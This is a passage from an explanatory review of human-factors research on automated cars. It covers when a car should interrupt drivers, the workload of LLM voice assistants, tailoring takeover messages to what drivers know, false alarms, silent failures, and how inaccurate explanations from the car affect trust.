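A real manager would probably achieve less than the one in the experiment. Drivers had to answer every message, one after another, which is far more demanding than hearing an occasional message about the coolant. The manager also never missed a cut-in, because they were all scripted in the simulator. A real car has to detect the other vehicle moving across, and by then the message may already be playing.

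### Asking drivers whether now is a good time

To find out what keeps drivers busy besides cut-ins, Semmens and colleagues questioned people while they drove. Their 63 drivers each drove a Toyota Prius for about 50 minutes around a 25.8-kilometre loop of motorway, suburban and city roads. Every 30 to 120 seconds, a recorded voice asked, "Is now a good time?" The researchers had told the drivers to imagine that the car had useful but non-critical information for them.

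Of 2,734 responses, 77.9% were "yes". Some drivers always said yes, while several said it less than half the time. Age, gender and driving experience made no significant difference.

Drivers said they liked being asked while they waited at a red light or drove straight in light traffic, and disliked it while they were merging, turning, or trying to make sense of the navigation. Some of their reasons would be very hard for a car to detect. One driver said no because of a Ferrari in the next lane, and others were enjoying their music.

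Getting lost was one of the clearest signs of a bad moment for a message. Drivers said no 33% of the time when they were off their route and 19% when they were on it. A car's navigation system can detect this easily, but only if the driver is using it rather than a phone.

The researchers then trained a program to predict the answers from five seconds of data before each question, using measurements that most cars already record: speed, steering angle, accelerator position and brake pressure. When set to catch 80% of the bad moments, the program allowed messages in only 35% of the good ones. Adding perfect information about the next three seconds improved the result only a little.

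A car that spoke at random would choose a bad moment about one time in five. With the program set this way, it would do so about one time in eight, but it would also stay silent through nearly two-thirds of the good moments. Missing those moments may be acceptable if a message can wait a minute for the next opportunity, but the improvement is modest for a driver who hears many messages.

The answers are drivers' own opinions, so they can't show whether a "good" moment was also safe. The drivers also heard no information after saying yes, and they might have answered differently if a yes had led to a long message. Martelaro, Semmens and colleagues (2022) later published recordings from 61 of the drivers, in a dataset also called *Is Now A Good Time?*, so that others could try to make better predictions.

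### When the car does the driving

Wang, Gupta and Martelaro (2025) studied much the same question for self-driving cars in *Non-Emergency Notification Timing for Drivers Doing Non-Driving-Related Tasks in Autonomous Vehicles*. Twenty-two people each took four simulated commutes at a desk, on different days. On the first day they chose their own activity. On the other days they played a running game, watched lectures or read short stories on a tablet, and the researchers paid them extra for doing well.

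Every one to five minutes, a sound repeated, growing louder, until the participant said whether it was a good or bad moment for a non-urgent notification. About 63% of the 700 answers were "good", a smaller share than in Semmens and colleagues' study, even though nobody had to drive.

After each trip, the participants explained how they had decided. The researchers sorted the explanations into four groups:

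- **Always available.** The notification didn't conflict with what they were doing.
- **Activity first.** Any moment when they were actively doing something else was bad.
- **Depends on the content.** Only the difficult parts of the game, lecture or story were bad moments.
- **Depends on state of mind.** Moments when they were tired or "in the zone" were bad.

Drivers who are always available don't need software to manage their notifications. For drivers who put the activity first, the car only has to detect that they are doing something. Drivers whose availability depends on the content of the activity are harder to accommodate, because the car has to detect how difficult the game is at that moment. The researchers suggest letting drivers choose between receiving every notification immediately and leaving the timing to the car.

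Participants' movements often showed when they had reached a natural break. Many hunched over the tablet while they concentrated, then sat up or glanced around between rounds of the game. Two of them suggested that the car notify them when they looked up to check the road.

Wang and colleagues trained a program on data from the 15 seconds before each sound, leaving out three people who had always answered "good". Of the remaining answers, 57.5% were "good", compared with 74% for the moments the program picked. A more cautious setting raised this to 80%, but the program then missed about half of the good moments.

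The model relied mostly on measurements of the participants' heads and eyes. Without any of these measurements, it did no better than chance, and data about the car's movement contributed little. A workload manager designed for manual driving would therefore rely on the wrong data, and would classify a driver playing a game on an empty motorway as free.

The program also worked less well for people it had never seen. With the cautious setting, 72% of the moments it picked for them were good, and its overall accuracy was about the same as if it had labeled every moment "good". A car could learn its owner's habits over time, but it would make more mistakes at first.

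Choosing a good moment doesn't guarantee that the driver will notice the message. Participants who were watching a lecture took about 6 seconds on average to notice the sound, probably because they were already listening to something. Those who were playing or reading took about 4 seconds on average.

### The load of talking to an assistant

Carmakers have begun to install voice assistants built on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. These can hold long conversations, so they may occupy a driver for minutes at a time.

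In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026), drivers talked to Google's Gemini Live on public roads in Maryland. The researchers recruited 32 people to get 24 usable participants, although the abstract says all 32 completed the tasks. Google paid for the study, and two of its employees are co-authors.

To measure mental load, the researchers fixed a small vibrating device to each driver's collarbone. It buzzed every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver had to press a button worn on one finger each time. People with less attention to spare miss more buzzes.

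| Task while driving | Buzzes missed |
|---|---|
| Following directions on the screen | 28.7% |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% |
| One question to Gemini Live | 44.5% |
| Longer conversation with Gemini Live | 43.0% |
| Memory test combined with arithmetic | 52.3% |

Talking to the assistant was about as demanding as a phone call, and both made drivers miss about 50% more buzzes than following directions did. Conversations didn't become more demanding as they went on, at least up to 14 exchanges or 6 minutes. Drivers glanced at the screen for 0.6 to 0.7 seconds at a time on average, well below the 2-second limit that US guidelines recommend.

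Monk and colleagues conclude that talking to the assistant is more demanding than following directions but less demanding than the memory test. That holds for the longer conversations, but the single question wasn't significantly easier than the memory test. They acknowledge that the buzzing test detects large differences in load better than small ones. The route avoided heavy traffic and highways, where the same conversation might be harder to manage.

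The paper treats a phone call as a low-risk benchmark because studies of everyday driving haven't found more crashes during hands-free calls. One likely reason is that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving more space, or falling silent when the road gets difficult, which they can do when they control the conversation. A car that starts conversations takes away some of that control, so the safety record of phone calls is weaker evidence for the safety of an assistant that speaks first. Monk and colleagues told drivers when to use the assistant and didn't have it interrupt them.

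Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *ChatGPT on the Road*. Forty drivers (average age 24) each took three simulated drives of about 15 minutes without automation. They had no assistant on one drive, an assistant that only made scripted remarks on another, and a ChatGPT-based assistant they could talk to on another. With the ChatGPT assistant, they accelerated more evenly and kept a steadier lane position, which varied by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 without an assistant.

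Steadier driving isn't necessarily safer. Teh and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether mental load makes lane-keeping worse or better. They also note that people under load tend to fix their eyes on the road straight ahead and notice less at the sides. Bond and colleagues didn't measure reaction times or mental load, so they can't tell a relaxed driver from one with a narrowed view. Their drivers also chose when to talk, apart from the scripted remarks after events such as a sudden cut-in.

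Some conversation may help drivers who have too little to do. Bond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a verbal task late in an 80- to 90-minute drive improved tired drivers' lane-keeping. This could matter for a Level 2 driver on an empty motorway, who has to stay alert without steering. A workload manager that only guards against overload would keep the car quiet when conversation might be useful.

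### How a car can estimate load

No signal shows load directly, and a signal that works for one kind of busy driver may be useless for the other.

| Signal | Driver busy with the road | Driver busy with another task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, pedals and speed | Some use | None, as the car is making the inputs | Many bad moments look like good ones |
| Navigation | Shows when the driver is lost | Little use | The driver may be navigating by phone |
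| Eyes and head | Show where the driver is looking | The most useful signal so far | Habits differ between people |
| Use of a phone or tablet | Shows distraction | Some use | The car needs access to the device |
| Skin, heart and brain signals | Uncertain | Uncertain | They change for many reasons |
| Button presses in response to a buzz | Good for large differences | Possible, but intrusive | The test is itself an extra task |

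Drivers supervising a Level 2 system are a difficult case because their hands and feet reveal little about how busy they are. Teh, Semmens, Monk and Bond studied people driving by hand, and Wang's participants had no duty to supervise, so their results don't show how well a car could judge how busy a Level 2 driver is.

Eye cameras can measure pupil size as well as gaze direction. Pupils widen when people think hard, and Wang and colleagues' participants had much wider pupils while they played the game. But their pupils were no wider when they read than when they watched lectures, even though they rated reading as more demanding. Pupils also respond to light, which changes constantly in a moving car. If people recline their seats, the camera may not see their faces at all.

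Body signals have similar problems. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) studied 38 drivers in a simulator whose car drove itself and then asked them to take over. Before the request, the drivers did nothing else, held a conversation or did a memory task. Wrist sensors recorded their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat and stress.

Three of the five skin measurements didn't change significantly with the task. One of the other two, the number of sudden rises, was lower when drivers had something to do, although stress should increase it. The number of rises per minute didn't change, so the difference may only reflect how long each recording lasted. Drivers also rated takeovers after the memory task as about a third less mentally demanding than takeovers after doing nothing. The researchers had expected the opposite.

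The hazard on the road mattered much more. Drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with a pedestrian who had walked into the road and about 6.5 seconds less to get past a crashed car, and neither the conversation nor the memory task changed this significantly. The times begin at the driver's first input, so they show how long the manoeuvre took, not how ready the driver was to start. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is too coarse to reliably show a delay like the 0.2 seconds that Teh and colleagues found.

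Measurements can fail too. In this laboratory experiment, the researchers discarded the wrist data of four people because the device hadn't recorded, and the brain recordings of nine because of a mistake in the procedure. A car would also have to cope with drivers who wear a watch loosely or not at all.

For now, the road is probably the best guide to how busy drivers are when they are driving, and their head and eyes are probably the best guide when the car is driving. A car that changes between levels of automation would have to switch from one guide to the other. The adaptive time budgets that Liang and colleagues propose depend on similar estimates, but a mistake there is more serious, because if the car wrongly judges a driver ready, the driver gets too little time to take over.

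### What can't wait, and what goes stale

A workload manager must never delay a takeover request or a collision warning, however busy the driver is. Wang and colleagues describe how designers rank notifications. Some require immediate action, some tell the driver about something to deal with later, some offer optional information, and some can be ignored. Only those that require immediate action should interrupt the driver at any moment.

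Delay can move a message up this ranking. Suppose a car at 120 km/h wants to tell its Level 2 driver to leave by the next exit, and the driver needs 10 seconds to change lanes comfortably. The car travels 333 metres in that time, plus 400 metres during a 12-second hold or 700 metres during a 21-second hold. For the longer hold to be safe, the message would have to be ready more than a kilometre before the exit, not counting the time the driver needs to hear it.

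Other messages lose their value if they wait. "Heavy traffic ahead" is pointless once the car has joined the queue, though "Coolant level low" is usually as useful a minute later. News of a later arrival can also wait; Hamid and colleagues' passengers accepted hearing it 20 seconds late. A well-designed message manager would give each message a time limit and, once that expired, drop the message or show it silently.

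A time limit is also the best solution when the driver is watching a film without breaks. The car could wait for the driver to look up and, if the limit was approaching, give the message at the least disruptive moment left. Several of Wang and colleagues' participants wanted quieter cues, such as light or vibration, and some wanted a preview to judge how important the message was.

Releasing all the held messages together could overload the driver again, so a manager also has to space them out. Drivers in Teh and colleagues' experiment coped well with three messages in a row after the delay, but those were short texts that needed only a yes or no answer.

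It is harder to decide when to tell the driver about a planned takeover. If a Level 3 car is ten minutes from its motorway exit, the notice can wait for the next break in the driver's film. At one minute, it can't wait much longer, but it needn't sound like an alarm. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which takeover requests still startled some people after several days of practice, even though the car gave them 60 seconds to respond.

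## How should messages change with what the driver already knows?

Even a well-timed message wastes the driver's attention if it repeats what they know, and it fails if it relies on something they don't. "Thick fog, take over" is enough for a driver who knows that the car can't detect lane markings in thick fog, but a driver who doesn't know this may wonder why a car that was driving normally can't continue.

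Three kinds of knowledge matter: system knowledge (how the automation works and where it fails), familiarity (experience of the same kind of event), and the current view (what the driver can see at that moment). A driver can have any of these without the others. For example, an owner who has studied the manual may never have taken over at speed, and someone who has taken over at twenty sets of roadworks may be looking at a phone when the next one appears.

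| What the driver has | What the car can leave out | What the driver still needs |
|---|---|---|
| System knowledge | Why fog or a sharp bend leads to a takeover request | That the car is near a limit now, and which one |
| Familiarity | What to do, and in what order | What is different this time, such as which lane is free |
| Current view | The name of an obvious hazard | Whether the car has detected it, and whether it caused the request |

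Extra words can be useless when they tell drivers something they already know. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wright and others in which young drivers were more likely to avoid a crash when the car said "crosswalk ahead" than when it said "take over control". Drivers who heard "crosswalk ahead" also did better than those who heard "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians". Licensed drivers already know to look for pedestrians at a crossing, so the longer message probably just took longer to hear.

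A driver who can see a hazard doesn't always know why the car is asking them to take over. Matsuo and colleagues give the example of a car that issues a takeover request in thin fog just before a sharp bend. The driver can see both the fog and the bend but may not know which one the car can't handle, so they may hesitate over whether to brake or steer first. If the request includes the words "sharp curve", the driver knows the bend is the reason.

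### Instruction before the first drive

Drivers can learn something about an automated system before they first switch it on. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021), in *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, tested how much they need to know. They gave 100 people with no experience of automated driving one of five levels of instruction, then put them in a simulated Level 3 car. One group learned nothing in advance. Others learned that the system had limits, what a takeover request was, or what some typical situations looked like, and the last group learned all of this.

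Describing typical situations to drivers raised the share of successful takeovers from 55% to 95%. Explaining what a takeover request was cut the response time at the first request from 5.48 to 3.62 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 62 metres in the 1.86 seconds saved. Describing a few typical situations also worked better than giving a full list, even in situations that nobody had explained.

The same researchers had earlier compared two ways of describing a limit, in *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers* (Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki, 2020). Some people in a simulated Level 2 car had read about the system's functions, for example that it cannot recognise static objects on the road. Others had read about scenes, such as a motorway lane closed because of fallen objects. Those who had read about scenes intervened safely 95% of the time and reacted in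 2.0 seconds on average, against 88% and 2.3 seconds for the others. A driver who has learned that the system cannot recognise static objects has to work out in the moment that a row of cones is one. This may be why, in another experiment that Matsuo and colleagues cite, reading the user manual didn't help people decide correctly when to take over.

The benefit also appears in a real car. *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver's roles* (Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues, 2021) reports a test-track study of 32 younger drivers and 24 older ones, whose average age was 71. Half learned only that they might have to take over. The other half also learned what the alerts looked and sounded like, and heard examples of when to expect them. In both age groups, more of the better-informed drivers succeeded at every request. Because these drivers received the alert descriptions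 and the examples together, the study can't show how much of the benefit came from recognising the alert.

Practising takeovers helps new drivers in ways that instruction alone doesn't. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, trained 48 new drivers in three groups. The first learned only how to operate the system. The second also learned about its limits and the driver's responsibilities, and the third had the same instruction plus four practice takeovers with feedback. The second and third groups took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the first. Practice made drivers no faster than instruction alone, but it lowered their workload, and the third group kept closer to the middle of the lane than the first.

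These studies tested people soon after the lesson, whereas an owner may have to remember it for months. In the 100-person study by Zhou and colleagues, the lesson's benefit shrank as people went through more requests, though it didn't vanish. Matsuo and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers forget, but the people who had no lesson may also have caught up as they gained experience.

### What repeated takeovers teach

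Repeated takeovers make drivers faster at taking over and less likely to crash, according to earlier findings cited in *Highly automated driving*, a study of 113 drivers. But practice at taking over doesn't necessarily teach drivers when they will need to. Matsuo and colleagues tested this with 45 people in their twenties, in a simulated Level 3 car at 80 km/h. The car couldn't handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres, and everyone read about both limits beforehand. Each person then went through 13 situations with different mixtures of fog and bends. In eight of them, the car issued a takeover request 10 seconds before it reached its limit.

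One group heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the cause, as in "Thick fog, take over!" The third group heard the cause and then, 5 seconds after switching the automation back on, a 10-second explanation of why the car couldn't cope, including the limit in metres.

Finally, the researchers staged a silent failure. As the car approached a sharp bend in clear weather, its automation switched off without asking the driver to take over. Drivers who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. Afterwards, everyone took a test on which of the 13 situations the car could handle.

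| What drivers heard | Median test score out of 13 | Took over before the car switched off | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over!" | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| The cause and "take over!" | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| The same, plus an explanation afterwards | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

A score of 9 out of 13 is only one point better than a person would get by answering "no" every time, because the car couldn't handle eight of the situations. After eight takeovers, the typical driver in the "Take over!" group had learned very little about the car's limits.

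Hearing the cause improved drivers' answers but hardly changed what they did when the car failed. Only the group that also heard the explanation usually took over in time. That explanation came when the driver was no longer busy, and the three groups reported similar workload. *Why do I have to drive now?*, by Körber's group, had found that late explanations made drivers feel they understood the system, but Matsuo and colleagues point out that their actual understanding was never tested.

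The evidence has weak points. The difference in takeover timing between the second and third groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The spoken explanation also included the limits in metres, which drivers needed for the test. No driver had another task, so all of them could have been watching for the bend. The failure also came soon after the last lesson. Each cause came up four times, so the study can't show whether one explanation would have been enough. A car could still reasonably explain the first few takeovers of each kind and then stop.

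### Showing where and saying why

The form of an explanation affects how well a newcomer learns from it. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) tested this in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load* with 41 licensed drivers who were new to racing. Each person drove on a simulated racetrack, watched an automated car drive four laps, and then drove again. The aim was for them to learn the racing line, the path through the bends that allows the fastest lap.

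During two of the four laps, three groups received explanations. The "what" information was similar to an instruction message about where to position the car, such as "Move the car to the left edge of the track." The "why" information was the reason, for instance that a wider arc through the next turn preserves momentum. One group saw the "what" as a green line projected on the track, and the others heard it. No group saw the line without hearing the reasons.

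| Group | Closeness to the racing line, compared with watching only | Gain in top speed and acceleration, compared with watching only | Load score after watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched only | – | – | 13.1 |
| Heard "what" | 0.3 m better* | Smaller* | 14.0 |
| Heard "what" and "why" | No significant difference | No significant difference | 14.2 |
| Saw "what", heard "why" | 0.3 m better* | No significant difference | 11.9 |

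*Statistically significant.

People who heard only where to go learned to follow the line, but their top speed improved by 9 mph (14 km/h) less than that of people who had just watched. The researchers think this group concentrated on position and neglected speed, which came up only in the reasons they didn't hear. One participant in the group said they couldn't generalise without a reason for each move.

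The group that saw the line and heard the reasons reported the lowest load. Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to the work of turning words into a place. A person who hears "the left edge" has to picture where that is, find it on the track, and guess how far left to go. A line on the track removes that step and leaves the voice free for the reasons, which are hard to draw. When the position and the reasons were both spoken, they never overlapped, but people still had to absorb one after the other, and many called the amount overwhelming.

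The researchers started from the theory that speech suits driving because the driver's eyes are already busy. Their result suggests that speech loses this advantage when it describes a position. Most people who heard the positions said they would have preferred to see them.

The four load scores didn't differ significantly, so the driving results and the interviews are stronger evidence for the line. The participants were also watching a car drive, so they could follow the line. A Level 3 driver who is reading would miss it. For a driver who is looking ahead, a display could show which lane to use while a voice gives the reason. A driver who already knows the reason would need only the display.

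### Agreed abbreviations

Once drivers know what a message means, the car can shorten it. A tone can replace a whole sentence if the driver has learned which one it stands for, because the tone only has to remind the driver of that sentence. Four tones can stand for only four sentences, however long, so codes like these suit events that recur.

Suppose the car in Situation A, with 7 seconds left at 120 km/h, has to tell the driver "Obstacle in your lane, left lane free." Speaking these seven words takes 2.1 to 2.8 seconds, during which the car covers 70 to 93 metres. If a half-second double tone from the left-hand speaker replaced them, the car would cover 17 metres during the message. The tone would save 1.6 to 2.3 seconds, or 53 to 77 metres.

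A driver who has forgotten the code hears only an alarm. They know that something is wrong but have to find the free lane themselves. In the 100-person study by Zhou and colleagues, people responded 1.9 seconds later if they didn't know what a takeover request was. The same delay here would cancel most of the time saved, leaving 1.5 seconds for the manoeuvre in Situation A instead of 3.4. Forgetting what a tone means is a smaller gap in knowledge, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

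A driver who is new to the car could misunderstand a tone that comes from one side. In many cars, a warning sound comes from the side where the danger is. Someone used to such a car would take a tone from the left to mean a hazard on the left, and might steer right, into an occupied lane. Arabian and colleagues found the same confusion with the spoken word "Left".

The safest codes therefore include something that needs no teaching. Adding the words "Go left" to the tone takes 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, and an arrow on the display takes no listening time. The car could also teach the code by playing the tone with the full sentence during planned takeovers, such as motorway exits. It could drop the words after several of these and bring them back if the driver went months without hearing the tone. No experiment here has tested such a schedule, and a short lesson may not be enough, judging by how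 Chu and colleagues' drivers reacted to newly learned vibration patterns. Practice also changes how much a cue helps. In Berger and colleagues' experiment, informative cues helped most at the start, and their benefit shrank but did not disappear.

### Estimating what a driver knows

Kaufman (2025) argues in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* that most designs treat all people and situations the same. One objection to tailoring messages to each driver is that a car can't know what its driver knows. It can only measure things that tend to accompany knowledge, and each can mislead.

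Hours of use are easy to record but are a poor measure of how well a driver knows the car's limits. A driver with 300 hours on dry motorways may never have received a takeover request in fog. The driver may even have become more confident over those hours without learning anything about where the car fails.

Past takeovers are a better guide, but the "Take over!" group in Matsuo and colleagues' experiment still knew little after eight of them. Drivers can also still differ after a few takeovers. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, a study on public roads, found no significant change in how much drivers watched the road over four takeovers in one day. Some looked away most of the time, and others mostly watched the road. A more useful record would list takeovers by cause and note whether the driver had heard an explanation of each.

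Gaze is the best evidence of what a driver can currently see. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites research that used eye tracking to predict situation awareness during takeovers. But a driver can look at a hazard without understanding it. In the example with fog and a bend, a camera could confirm that the driver was looking ahead, but not whether they thought the fog or the bend had caused the request.

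A driver's preferences don't show how much they know about the car. In a study by Hamid and colleagues, passengers who already trusted automated cars were happier with a quiet one, but people may trust a car because they don't know its limits.

If the car overestimates what the driver knows, the driver may face a hazard without the information they need, whereas underestimating it adds a few unnecessary words. So when there is time, the car should give the full message unless it has good evidence that the driver already knows the content. When there isn't time, it should rely on signals that anyone can understand.

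Records of what a driver knows are less reliable in a shared car, because the car's history may include other people's driving. The car can keep a separate record for each key or phone, which works in a household unless somebody borrows another person's key. A rented car has no record of a new driver. That driver may understand takeovers from using another car, but not know where this model fails or what its tones mean.

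Training at the dealership doesn't reach these drivers. The UK's Department for Transport has suggested training modules inside the car as well as demonstrations at the point of sale, according to the training study by Wang and colleagues. The modules could be short, since a few typical situations were enough in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Before an unfamiliar driver first switches on the automation, the parked car could play its takeover request, explain what it means and show two or three scenes in which to expect it.

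## What happens when messages are wrong, missing or too frequent?

Warning software can sound an alarm when there is no hazard (a false alarm) or fail to sound one when there is (a missed alarm). Engineers can make one of these mistakes less common by changing how sure the software must be before it sounds an alarm, but the other then becomes more common.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when real hazards are rare. Suppose a car's collision warning system assesses 10,000 situations that might be dangerous, such as a car ahead slowing down, and 10 of them will end in a crash unless the driver acts. If the system sounds an alarm in 99% of the dangerous situations and 1% of the harmless ones, it will give about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

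With 10 hazards and 9,990 cases without one, the system gives 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 correct alarms and 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false ones. So 9.9 of the 109.8 alarms are correct, or about 9%. The table also shows the results for a stricter system and for hazards that are ten times rarer.

| Case | Dangerous situations | Hazards caught | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
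|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector | 10 | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Same detector, stricter setting | 10 | 94% | 0.1% | 9.4 | 10.0 | 48% |
| Good detector, rarer hazards | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1.0 | 100.0 | 1% |

The stricter setting removes 90% of the false alarms, but the system misses 6 in every 100 hazards instead of 1. About half of the remaining alarms are still false.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that because collisions are rare, few warnings would precede a real one, even in sensitive systems with a low false-alarm rate. Data from real roads support this. In *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context*, analysts watched video of over 2,000 warnings in two modern car models and judged that a crash was possible and imminent in only nine,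 or fewer than one in 200. Many of the other warnings may still have been triggered by something real, such as a braking car that the driver had already noticed.

Earlier warnings cause more unnecessary alerts, because more of the hazards disappear before the car reaches them. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this as a basic trade-off between giving drivers more time and alerting them unnecessarily. The trade-off also applies to takeover requests, which drivers may take for false alarms if they come too early.

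### How drivers respond after false alarms

One false warning seems to have little immediate effect. In the simulator study *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, more than two-thirds of drivers took their foot off the accelerator, and about 6% braked. Drivers glanced at the speedometer but didn't look for any other cause.

Repeated false alarms can change how drivers respond to real ones. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with 64 drivers who steered and braked for themselves in a simulator. Each met five dangerous events and 12 harmless ones, such as a vehicle ahead slowing gently to turn. One group had no warning system, and another heard alarms only for the five dangerous events. The other two groups also heard 12 alarms they didn't need:

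- One group heard them during the harmless events, so drivers could work out what had caused them. Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms.
- The other group heard them about 100 metres before or after those events, so the alarms seemed random. Lees and Lee reserve the term "false alarms" for these.

The system with unnecessary alarms and the one with random alarms were each right only 29% of the time, but drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the random ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, drivers rated their trust at 3.8 for the system with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 for the accurate one and 2.5 for the random one.

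The difference carried over to four of the dangerous events, which developed gradually. Drivers who had heard random alarms slowed down less and swerved more often than drivers with the accurate system. Those who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. When a parked car suddenly pulled out at the end of the drive, the groups didn't differ significantly, perhaps because it happened too quickly for trust to affect how drivers reacted.

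Even with the random system, distracted drivers lifted their foot off the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers without warnings. The alarms also came far more often than they would on a real road. Drivers with the two unreliable systems heard 17 alarms in about 25 kilometres, roughly a hundred times the rate in a road test that Lees and Lee cite.

Other results conflict. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warnings whether or not the system was fairly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers responded to alarms about equally often at different false alarm rates. The safest conclusion from Lees and Lee's experiment is that it matters whether drivers can see what set the alarm off. A message giving the reason for an alarm could help drivers understand one that would otherwise seem random, even if it was unnecessary.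 Lees and Lee expect frequent alarms to annoy drivers even when they are understandable.

### Failures the car doesn't notice

Lees and Lee distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is counting on the system to sound one. False alarms weaken compliance. Missed alarms are most dangerous to drivers who rely heavily on the system, because they take silence to mean that the road is clear.

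A silent failure is an automation failure that the car doesn't detect and so doesn't announce. For example, the software may fail to recognise a pedestrian and plan a path straight through them. The driver gets no takeover request, because the car issues one only when it detects something it can't handle. Engineers can add a second detector to check the first, but both will miss some hazards.

At Level 2, the driver has to catch silent failures. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments showing how hard this is. In one, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly when lane-keeping failed silently, and drifted out of their lane more. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. A Level 3 driver who is reading will probably notice nothing, so the car must be designed so that such failures are extremely rare.

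### Showing what the car perceives and plans

Wang and colleagues tested whether a display could help Level 2 drivers notice silent failures themselves. They reported the experiment in April 2026. Their 48 drivers, aged 23 to 42, sat in a moving simulator that projected graphics onto the view of the road. Each driver had one of four displays:

- no graphics;
- a perception display, which drew coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected;
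- a plan display, which drew a green line along the car's path for the next 3 to 5 seconds and shaded the area it needed for stopping;
- both displays together.

Half of the drivers drove by day and half by night. Each practised with one silent failure, then met six on a city route. In three of the six, a hazard such as roadworks was in plain view. In the other three, a hazard such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle was hidden at first. The car gave no alarm, but the graphics contained a clue, because either the hazard had no box around it or the green line ran straight through it.

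After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness and their trust in the car. The table compares each display with no graphics.

| Display | Situation awareness (average 5.2) | Trust (average 45.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | +0.61* | No significant difference |
| Plan | No significant difference | +15.5* |
| Both | No significant difference | +20.8* |

*Statistically significant.

Drivers were less aware of the situation when the car showed both what it detected and what it planned to do than when it showed only what it detected. The researchers suspect that the combined display was too cluttered. Drivers who saw the car's plans trusted it much more than those who didn't, even though it failed in the same six places for everyone.

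Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events counted, with 1.1 seconds to spare on average. None of the three displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. All three had a significant indirect effect, in which the display raised awareness and awareness made a takeover more likely. The researchers conclude that the graphics help by letting drivers find the problem for themselves.

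That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had avoided the hazard, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the ratings. For the plan display, the indirect benefit (+0.33 on the model's scale) and the direct effect (−0.34, not significant) almost cancel out. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

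Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more than the graphics. Drivers had about a second more to spare when the hazard was in plain view, and 0.6 seconds less at night than during the day. The paper's discussion describes drivers as more aware at night, but their awareness ratings were lower then.

A missing box around a pedestrian is also hard to notice, because the driver has to spot the pedestrian and then realise that the car hasn't. A planned path drawn through the pedestrian is easier to see, and Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing the path on the windscreen did improve takeovers after silent failures.

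### When the explanation is wrong

A car can also drive correctly but explain its driving wrongly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Robert Kaufman and colleagues tested how people react to this. They showed 232 people online short videos of a simulated automated car, each in three versions. The car drove correctly and identically in all three, and only the spoken and written explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation gave that reason. Another correctly described the braking but gave a cyclist as the reason. The worst gave a cyclist as the reason and also described the car as merging right.

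| Average rating, from 0 to 10 | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All of these differences were significant. People lost confidence in the driving even though the driving hadn't changed. In the worst version, their confidence fell about half a point more when the announced action would have caused a crash if the car had taken it.

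Participants' general trust in automated cars was no lower after the experiment than before it, but they felt they understood less about why such cars make their decisions. The errors therefore damaged their view of the car they watched more than their view of the technology. However, they only watched videos and never had to decide in traffic whether to take over.

A driver can reasonably doubt the car's driving when its explanation is wrong if the same software produces both. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, for example, may mispredict where that person will go. But if separate software writes the explanation, whether it is right or wrong is little evidence of how well the car drives.

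### Why trust ratings don't measure safety

The participants could spot the errors because they were watching the road. A driver who looks up from a book hasn't been watching and may believe a wrong explanation. The paper cites an experiment on another kind of software in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and accept what the system told them.

Believing the system too much is a form of over-reliance, which means depending on the automation more than its performance justifies. Studies disagree on whether explanations reduce or increase over-reliance. In one simulator study cited in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers who had experienced false alarms did better when the system missed a real hazard. They had learned to ignore the system, so its silence misled them less.

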